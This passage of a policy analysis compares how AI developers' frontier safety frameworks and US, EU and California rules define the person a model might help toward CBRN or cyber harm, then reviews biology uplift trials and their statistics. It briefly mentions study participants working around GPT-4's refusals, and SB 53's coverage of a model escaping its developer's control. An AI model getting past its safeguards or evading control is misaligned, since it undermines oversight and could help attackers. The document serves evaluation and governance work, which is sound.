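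At OpenAI and Microsoft, the actor partly determines how serious a threshold is. Meta assigns the same level to any model that substantially contributes to one of its framework's outcomes, whoever the actor is. A model that helps a low-skilled cell with a known weapon is High, and so is a model that helps a well-resourced group with a new weapon. Meta requires safeguards that reduce either to "moderate or lower" before deployment.

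A model is Critical if its continued development could itself contribute to a scenario, or if its deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned form of release. The form of release can therefore change the level. For example, a model that uniquely enables a small cell to succeed might be High if Meta kept it behind its own filters. The same model would probably be Critical if Meta planned to publish the weights, because the cell could then remove the safeguards.

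Meta starts from outcomes because, it argues, they are "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any particular model. That is plausible, and starting from outcomes also lets Meta add a new actor without redefining its levels. But the decision then depends on the phrase "substantially contribute", which Meta does not quantify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly criticizes five companies, including Meta and xAI, because their updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Meta also gives no likelihood for any outcome, which it would need in order to set what the Frontier Model Forum calls a risk threshold, a combination of likelihood and severity.

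Meta does consider the actor when it chooses its outcomes. Each outcome must be "net new", meaning not yet possible without general-purpose AI. The test takes in scale, actor and cost, much like the one OpenAI uses to choose which risks to track. Known weapons pass it only because the people in question cannot yet make them. The second outcome is harder to justify as net new, since some governments have produced high-impact biological weapons. It may be new for private groups, but Meta does not limit it to them. Meta's baseline, "without access to general-purpose AI", also still allows the actor to use specialised biology software, whereas Google DeepMind's exclusion of generative AI may rule it out.

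Meta names no actor in its cyber outcomes. It measures difficulty by human effort, as with flaws that would take "human expert teams one month or more" to find. In 2025 it compared the cost of an automated attack with black-market prices, but it now compares the cost or time with what would be feasible without frontier AI. It also changed the target of its main scenario from a company with the best available protection to one with typical protection, and added large-scale casualties or significant financial loss as a condition.

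### xAI's test scores

xAI went furthest in replacing the actor with a number. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) listed six benchmarks for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, with an example limit for each. Safeguards would be adequate "only if" scores stayed within the final limits. The table shows three of the draft limits beside the results in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge.

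| Benchmark | Example limit, February 2025 | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1%, expert virologists | 67.4% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | 90.0% |
| WMDP, cyber | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 90.1% |

The last column doesn't show that Grok 4.6 broke a rule, because the draft limits were only examples and xAI ran at least the two biology tests without its production safeguards. The limits seem to apply to models with safeguards, so a very knowledgeable model could have complied by refusing to answer. All six limits were below the reference scores for human experts or existing models, so a capable model would probably have had to refuse many questions, or lose some of its knowledge, to stay under them.

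xAI dropped the limits from the finished policy. The version that xAI (2025) dated 20 August instead set a limit on answers to "restricted" biology and chemistry questions from an internal benchmark, requiring an answer rate of less than 1 in 20. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from AI Lab Watch, called the loss of the draft's evaluation thresholds the biggest difference between the two texts. On 30 December, xAI (2025) repeated the 1-in-20 limit and promised to add others.

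The current version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June. It still refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no numerical values for any risk. Yet xAI states in the model card that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Outsiders can't verify that the model scored below the thresholds without knowing their values. The claim of limited uplift is surprising for a model that scored about three times as high as expert virologists, though a high score alone doesn't establish that the model would help them.

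xAI's weapons thresholds never mentioned anyone like "an already-trained actor." The company describes actors more fully when it discusses cyber attacks. In December it reported that its models were still less capable than a human professional. By June it wrote that frontier models in general could already lower barriers for "less sophisticated actors" and speed up the work of well-resourced ones. It set no numerical threshold for either group.

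### Who benefits from a high score

xAI's stated reason for using benchmarks is "to transparently measure our models' safety properties". A published limit on an available test is indeed easier to check than a description of a person. For example, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a score of 0.29 on the Virology Capabilities Test for one of Amazon's models. Anyone can see that this is above 15%. Whether the model could enable a non-expert to "reliably" produce a weapon, as Amazon's threshold requires, is a matter of judgement.

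Vague wording is a widespread problem, which strengthens the case for numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25% for defining how much risk is tolerable, and criticised thresholds that use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. However, xAI had given up much of the advantage of numerical limits by August 2025, when it tied its only one for weapons to a private benchmark that outsiders could not run. In December it still listed public benchmarks, which outsiders could run, but without pass marks.

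A score also doesn't show whom the model would help. Suppose a test has 50 questions that beginners find hard and 50 that specialists find hard. One model correctly answers all of the beginners' questions and ten of the specialists', while another answers all of the specialists' and ten of the beginners'. Both score 60%, but the first is more useful to a novice and the second to an expert. A developer could publish separate scores for the two sets of questions, but it would then be describing actors again.

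An answer rate has the same weakness. Suppose a model has a 1 in 20 chance of answering each restricted question, and every rephrasing gives the user another independent chance. After 20 attempts, an expert who lacks a single fact has a 64% chance of getting it (1 − 0.95²⁰). A novice who needs ten facts and makes 20 attempts at each has about a 1.2% chance of getting them all (0.64¹⁰). Real refusals are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but the same limit can protect much better against a novice than against an expert.

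Results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refused all the dangerous biology questions in one set and 90.7% of the most severe dual-use questions in another. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) then reported that the model refused 59.2% of 46 red-team tasks from LatchBio, an outside evaluator, which had hidden the hazard in data or mislabelled files. Grok 4.6 was the strongest model in LatchBio's comparison, and the tasks were probably harder to recognise as dangerous than xAI's own. But a company with a 1-in-20 limit could pass on the first set and fail on the other two.

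Score limits can also go out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. If nearly every new model passes the easier questions, a limit on the overall score may no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest. The developer then has to choose a harder test and a new limit, whereas a description of a novice can stay the same when the test changes.

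Meta uses scores more narrowly, to decide when to begin closer testing. Once a model performs well enough on relevant capabilities, Meta has people probe it for chemical, biological or cyber risks, with outside experts where appropriate. The scenarios this testing is meant to assess still involve low- or high-skilled actors. Meta does not publish the scores that trigger the testing, so outsiders cannot check whether it began on time.

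## How laws and official codes describe the actor

Laws and official codes mostly describe how good a model's help is, how much harm could follow or what the user intends. They rarely rank people by skill, as developers do. The table compares the wording on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in three official texts.

| Text | Person helped | Help | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
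| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023, since revoked | "non-experts" | Substantially lowers the barrier of entry | No figure |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | "malicious actors" | Significantly lowers barriers to entry, or increases the potential impact | No figure |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | None | "expert-level assistance" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |

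### The non-expert in the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published its first policy. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. Its first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons (quoted in CNAS, 2023).

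Of the three texts, this one is closest to a developer's threshold, because it defines the person receiving help by their lack of skill. But "non-expert" covers everyone from a layperson to an engineer with a doctorate, much like Amazon's "non-subject matter expert". The order was also less demanding than Anthropic's thresholds in that help with any one of the four steps was enough, whereas Anthropic's main table always requires help with deployment too.

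The definition included models that someone could easily modify because, as Paul Scharre of CNAS explains, users can cheaply train away a model's refusals. A company therefore could not avoid the definition by training its model to refuse.

The order's initial reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company could tell whether it had to report without judging whether its model might help a non-expert.

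President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His Executive Order 14409 of 2026 creates a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the accompanying oversight as voluntary, without licensing or advance clearance.

### Malicious actors in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes these providers as a small number of companies with the most advanced models. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

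METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the code, restates the code's description of CBRN risk. That description covers "attacks or accidents" that a model enables, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing "the potential impact achieved".

"Malicious" describes an actor's intent but not their skill or resources, so it can apply to a school-leaver, a virologist or a state program. The two kinds of help partly make up for this, since lower barriers matter most to people who could not otherwise attempt an attack and greater impact matters most to those who already could. Together they cover most of the combinations of actor and weapon that OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped from their thresholds.

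The code also covers people who mean no harm, because it includes accidents. If a model encourages a careless but well-meaning researcher to attempt dangerous work, the resulting accident counts as a CBRN risk. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for novices don't mention intent, so they could include that researcher too, but both companies describe the danger as deliberate misuse.

The code leaves the more exact definitions to companies, which sort each risk into tiers based on what a model can do. METR notes that the code does not prescribe the tiers in its template. For cyber attacks, METR suggests a tier for models that succeed half the time on challenges that would take "a median human expert eight hours". The expert's time measures how difficult the challenges are, and a model can reach the tier without helping anyone.

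### Expert-level assistance in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the harm in the table through a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of model behavior, such as "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. Others concern what the model does without meaningful human oversight, or its escape from the control of its developer or user.

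The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 requires both a certain amount of harm and a certain kind of help. Expert-level help with a weapon counts only if it could contribute to a single incident that causes the required amount of harm, so ten separate attacks that each killed ten people would not count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the two requirements as if either were enough, which would make expert-level help with a weapon a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could injure only one person.

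"Expert-level" describes the assistance, and the person receiving it could be anyone. The phrase most naturally means help as good as an expert would give. It could also mean help pitched at experts, but that reading would exclude a model that explained an expert's knowledge clearly enough for a novice to use, which is surely among the cases lawmakers had in mind.

California's law leaves open which expert a model's help must match, as does OpenAI's Critical threshold. Test scores might not do much to settle the question. Five months before California adopted the law, several models had outscored most of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test. If that is enough to make a model's help "expert-level", most current frontier models meet the condition, and only the size and likelihood of the harm matter. If "expert-level" also requires practical guidance that works in a laboratory,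 far fewer models may meet it.

The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion therefore covers information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. Advice tailored to a user's own failed experiment would rarely have a public equivalent.

The bill for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum notes is a narrower standard than California's "foreseeable and material risk". This wording defines the link between the developer and the harm but does not specify the user's training. Lawmakers revised the bill before it became final, so the phrase is better evidence of their first approach than of what the law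 requires of developers.

### Expert help that only experts can use

Suppose a model's advice on a known biological weapon is as good as a leading specialist's, but so terse that only experts can follow it. It raises experts' chance of success from 30% to 45% and does nothing for novices. A second model's advice is no more expert than a competent laboratory technician's, but it explains every step. It raises novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 12% and does nothing for experts. Both weapons could kill a thousand people.

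| Text | Terse specialist | Patient technician |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Outside the example about non-experts | Included |
| EU code, 2025 | Included | Included |
| California's SB 53 | Included if the risk is material | Open |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Below High | High |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Neither weapons threshold | Lower weapons threshold |

California's wording fits the terse model best, and the developers' wording fits the patient one. The earlier comparison of known and novel weapons assumed 0.2 attempts a year by experts and ten by novices. At those rates, the terse model adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 successful attacks a year, or about one every 33 years. The patient model adds 10 × 0.119 = 1.19 a year, roughly forty times as many. Yet a lawyer could argue that the patient model falls outside California's definition because a technician's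 help is not expert-level.

The best answer to that argument is that any advice that raises a novice's chance of success from almost zero to 12% must be expert-level in substance, no matter who else could have given it. The examples of help for novices in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework support this view, since they include information like an expert's. But plenty of useful laboratory advice comes from people who aren't experts, so this answer would not work for every case.

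The terse model raises a different question under California's law, which is whether its risk is "material". A developer could argue that one extra attack in 33 years is too unlikely to count. But at a thousand deaths per attack, that is about 30 expected deaths a year, which many people would consider material. The developer would have had a stronger case under New York's original wording, because a 3% chance in a given year hardly makes an attack probable.

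The executive order gave non-experts only as an example, so the government could still have argued that the terse model posed a serious risk to security. The model also fits the EU code's general description of CBRN risk because it enables attacks, even if experts face no barrier to entry. Under the code, the company would have to assess the risk but could still find it acceptable.

If the weapon were new and highly dangerous, the terse model could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold and perhaps Anthropic's upper one. None of the three official definitions distinguishes between known and novel weapons, so under them novelty would matter mainly because a new weapon might do more harm.

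### Why lawmakers can leave the actor out

A developer's threshold determines when stronger safeguards are due, so it has to specify a level of ability. SB 53 instead covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A company can calculate that number without testing whom the model helps. The law's definition of catastrophic risk then determines what the company must write about.

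A definition based on harm also covers small contributions from several groups. Suppose a model adds half a percentage point to novices' chance of success and 15 points to experts'. With the same numbers of attempts, this adds 0.08 attacks a year, 0.05 from novices and 0.03 from experts. A threshold that required a ten-point gain among novices would capture none of this increase. Under SB 53, the developer should consider the whole risk from its model, regardless of which group it comes from.

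The drawback is that nobody can estimate this risk without assuming who will try, how skilled they are and what resources they have. Because the law's definition omits these assumptions, companies make them in their own analysis, where they may be harder to see. Two developers could comply with the same law even if one studied graduates working alone and the other studied only teams with funding.

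Politics may also explain the choice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest American proposals failed and that "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Anthropic praised SB 53 for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. Defining a novice in statute would have reduced that flexibility, and legislators would have had to amend the definition if it proved wrong.

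### The companies' compliance frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their main framework as a statement of company policy and use another document to meet legal duties. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the fuller safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU code. It repeats OpenAI's main definitions of the novice and the expert but makes several changes to the surrounding text.

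| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and known weapons | No level | Tier 1 includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts" |
| Cyber attacks, second-highest level | No actor | "small organizations" |
| People who could cause harm | Described level by level | "malicious actors" in the general description of cyber and CBRN risks |
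| Severe harm | Death or grave injury to thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage |

The first tier partly restores the reference to experts that OpenAI removed when it dropped its Medium level in 2025. It groups models that lower barriers for experts with models that offer "minor uplift" or hardly any advantage over a search engine. The terse specialist model in the example would therefore be in the lowest tier, even though it raises experts' chances by half. The framework now mentions such a model, but doesn't guarantee any response to it, because OpenAI doesn't attach particular safeguards to each tier.

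OpenAI takes the phrase "malicious actors" almost word for word from the EU code. It uses the phrase to describe the risk as a whole, then returns a few pages later to the narrower categories of novices and experts in its tiers. It doesn't explain how the tiers apply to a malicious actor who is neither a novice nor an expert.

OpenAI's figures for harm come from California's SB 53, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI mentions only deaths. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured two hundred would meet the state's definition but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI could still treat the attack as severe, because it introduces the figure with "including".

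OpenAI lowered the figure from thousands of deaths to about fifty without lowering the tiers to match. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical threats, which OpenAI wrote with much larger disasters in mind. This matters little at Tier 2, because the phrase "known biological or chemical threats" sets no minimum size. At Tier 3, a new agent must be "highly dangerous", and one that could kill sixty people would probably not qualify.

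The two documents also differ from the law on nuclear weapons. California's definition and OpenAI's list of risks both include them, but Tier 2 covers only biological and chemical threats. A model that gave expert-level help with a nuclear weapon could therefore present a catastrophic risk under California's definition without clearly reaching a tier above the lowest.

Anthropic separates its voluntary policy from its legal compliance documents more completely. In a footnote to the policy, it says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions such as SB 53's "in separate compliance frameworks". It published the first of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to set out such plans.

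Anthropic's announcement describes a tiered system for cyber attacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but it doesn't say whom a model at each tier would help. Its list of risks also differs from that in the company's voluntary policy. Two months after the announcement, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy's thresholds, and the policy still has no threshold for cyber attacks. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* page still describes the compliance framework as the document for SB 53 and other regulation. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would therefore miss categories of risk for which the company has legal duties.

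### Enforcement and interpretation

The choice of document matters because, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed SB 53, developers must be accountable for the commitments in their published frameworks "or face monetary penalties". OpenAI now defines a novice in such a framework, as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". If OpenAI released a model after testing it only on people with no scientific background, California could ask whether the company had followed that definition. A dispute over the word "relevant" would then have legal consequences, which it did not have when the phrase appeared only in a voluntary policy.

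Companies can still change how they describe the actor. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. A switch from novices to experts would therefore become public, but nothing in the official definitions would forbid it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds "measurable, risk-tiered, and externally enforceable" and promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. OpenAI already calls its cyber thresholds "measurable", but it gives no number for how much a small organisation must gain.

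Industry definitions could also gain influence through the law. METR quotes a provision of SB 53 that requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the Frontier Model Forum's definition of "non-expert" became accepted as one of these practices, a developer that defines the actor differently might have to explain the difference. The Forum's definition would still not be binding, because the provision only requires a description.

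As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have interpreted "expert-level assistance", "malicious actors" or a company's definition of a novice in public guidance or an enforcement case. Regulators may have discussed the terms privately, since companies that follow the EU code send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. For now, each developer decides what these terms mean when it tests a model, and a regulator that disagreed would have no published ruling to cite.

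## From threshold wording to participants in uplift studies

Developers can run an uplift study to test whether a model helps the kind of person a threshold describes. Some participants do a task with the model, and others do the same task without it. The Frontier Model Forum considers such studies well suited to showing whether a model can help non-experts solve problems in a procedure. Before the study begins, someone has to turn the threshold's description of that person into a rule about who may take part.

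OpenAI once recruited study participants who matched its threshold wording almost word for word. Its beta framework of December 2023 gave an introductory biology course as an example of basic training. Six weeks later, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial with 100 participants, including 50 students who had each taken at least one university biology course. The other 50 were experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience in biology, a more exact description of experts than the framework gave.

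Most thresholds offer testers less guidance. Testers working from the phrase "basic technical backgrounds" have to decide which degrees or courses count, how much laboratory experience is too much, whom to exclude and how to check applicants' claims. They also have to decide how much practice participants get with the model, how long they have, and what the control group may use.

### Who counts as a novice

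OpenAI set a minimum level of training for students but no clear maximum. The students were more educated and experienced than the company had expected, with a median age of 25, so it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead set a maximum level of experience. Their laboratory trial included 153 adults who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in three specified techniques. Applicants didn't need a degree or any scientific training, but a chemist with a doctorate who had never used those techniques would also have counted as a novice.

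In practice, nobody with a doctorate took part. Half the participants came from biological subjects, about a third from other STEM subjects, and the rest from the humanities or other fields. Most were still undergraduates. Only 22 reported a bachelor's or master's degree, although an undergraduate degree is the example in Anthropic's threshold.

"Basic" implies both a minimum and a maximum level of training. A rule for Anthropic's lower threshold might require a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject and exclude anyone with a doctorate or more than 100 hours in a biology laboratory. For OpenAI's High threshold, the rule would also have to list the relevant subjects. These criteria are only illustrative, but two teams that used them would recruit similar people.

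Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited two groups for their computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people came from mostly non-scientific fields, such as English, film and creative writing, and 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. The STEM group fits Anthropic's threshold for novices but not necessarily OpenAI's, and a film graduate without other training fits neither.

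Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' self-reports. Hong and colleagues surveyed participants' biology experience, and 84% scored 10 or less out of 30, but they gave the survey only after the trial had begun. A short test of knowledge and practical skill before recruitment would be a better check, since people can misjudge their experience and may understate it to get a paid place.

Security requirements also affect who can take part. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check. This restriction was sensible for a study of dangerous information, but it excluded some of the people a misuse threshold is meant to cover.

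### Practice, time and the control group

A threshold doesn't usually specify how well the actor can use a model, though that skill can matter as much as a degree. On one of the molecular biology tests that Zhang and colleagues used, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult models scored 25.3%. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using models before assigning them to groups. OpenAI also trained its participants, for instance in asking a model for evidence and recognising invented answers. A study of unpractised users can understate what an attacker with months of practice would get from the same model.

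The time limits ranged from hours to weeks. OpenAI's participants had five hours and typically finished in about three. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest task, and Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours. Under Anthropic's 2024 definition, the threshold actor had up to a year. More time would not necessarily increase uplift, because the control group could also use it to catch up.

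In all these studies, the control group could use the internet but not language models. This is close to Google DeepMind's baseline, which excludes generative AI, and to OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, except that the control groups could also use newer websites and videos. It doesn't match Amazon's baseline, which includes any publicly available tool.

Hong and colleagues also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. A real novice could ask a friend or a stranger for help. The control group may therefore have had less help than the people it represented, which would make the models look more useful than they are.

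### Studies of written work

In OpenAI's trial, half the experts and half the students used only the internet, and the rest could also use GPT-4. All answered written questions about known biological threats. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

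The experts' greater uplift in these figures could come from the model, the people or both, because OpenAI gave the two groups different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the standard one. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, states only that uplift "may also depend" on the user's expertise.

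Anthropic ran smaller trials on a longer task. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans. The institute gives no criteria for the participants' degrees or laboratory experience. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes the tests as measuring how well the model advised "novices".

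*Claude 4*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, gives average scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for people using Claude Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. People using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people using Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, scored 1.70 times as high. The summary also reports a cutoff of 2.8 for this ratio, so Anthropic used a number in testing that it had not included in the threshold.

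The trial was too small to show whether the model's true ratio was above or below the cutoff, because the measured ratio of 2.53 was so close to 2.8. At the ends of the reported ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). The true uncertainty is probably narrower, because the two averages are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions.

The choice of participants also affects whether a model can reach the cutoff. With a control score of 25%, a perfect score of 100% would give a ratio of 4. If Anthropic had recruited more capable participants and the control group had scored 40%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 2.5, below the 2.8 cutoff.

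Anthropic has since run a virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *RSP Evaluations*, another third-party summary, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent that could carry out a series of steps by itself. The higher score is again about 2.5 times the control group's, but the task was different, so the similar ratio doesn't mean that Mythos Preview and Opus 4 are equally helpful. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. The summary omits the participants' training, so readers can't tell which threshold the trial informs.

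Few companies had published such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute listed one at Anthropic and none at six other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It apparently counted only tests of recent models, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

### When novices outscore experts

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains than OpenAI had. Across eight sets of biology tasks, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. They describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they rise faster than accuracy. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

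On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices without models scored 5.1% and those with models scored 27.7%, more than the expert average of 22.2%. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The extra time weakens the comparison with experts, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of novices, who worked under the same limit.

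On the longest task, the group with models did no better than the control group, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All the novices had received the key scientific paper in advance, so the models could not help them find it.

Participants with access used models with their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of them showed no sign of difficulty getting past those safeguards. Two years earlier, students in OpenAI's study had spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around GPT-4's refusals.

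### Novices in the laboratory

Written answers don't show whether someone can carry out the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. All ten attempted a harmless laboratory task that took about three days.

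On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without the model, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the o1 group 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three people in the control group succeeded after two attempts, but their figures for the separate attempts add up to two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the totals don't measure what novices could do without that help.

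Los Alamos National Laboratory had announced that its work with OpenAI on non-experts would follow the Preparedness Framework. But the pilot's recruitment rule did not match the framework's definition of a novice. The rule did not require any relevant training and would have admitted a physicist with a doctorate who had never worked in a wet laboratory.

In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in studies of novices doing harmless laboratory tasks. That month, Hong and colleagues began their much larger trial, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone worked without human guidance for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group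 had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together were a harmless stand-in for part of the laboratory work of producing a virus. Four participants with AI models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds don't specify whether the novice has a laboratory, so Hong and colleagues had to decide this for their study. They gave participants a laboratory and the materials, and did not ask them to combine the steps into a complete project. The success rates therefore don't show how many novices could obtain what they needed and complete a project by themselves.

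Some secondary results favoured the model group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, and that difference was statistically significant. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

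The weak laboratory results are surprising because Zhang and colleagues tested many of the same models and found large gains on written work. The participants and tasks differed, which could explain part of the gap. Practical skill probably explains some of it too. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants could have shown the models photographs of their work, but 40% never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have closed the gap.

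### What the 2026 trial could detect

A study's statistical power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. It depends on the number of participants, the size of the difference and how often the control group succeeds. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, but they expected far more people to complete the core tasks than did.

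| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for 90% power, using the trial's one-sided 5% test:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

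Here p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ the rate with them. For the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 that Hong and colleagues aimed for. Detecting a doubling of the observed 6.6% rate, to 13.2%, would take about 350 people per group, more than four times the actual group size.

There were only nine successes in total, so one more in the model group would have made the two groups' success rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

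The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut novices' chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. In percentage points, a standard calculation from the published counts gives a range from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence against the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected and the 22-point gain assumed in planning, but not against a doubling. This makes the result more reassuring for a developer that measures uplift in percentage points than for one that measures it as a multiple.

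### The estimate of 1.4 times

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. This gave them much more information, because 95 people succeeded at cell culture. They estimated that access to AI models would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

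A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with a stated probability, if the statistical model's assumptions hold. If 20% of novices could complete a new task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with an AI model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

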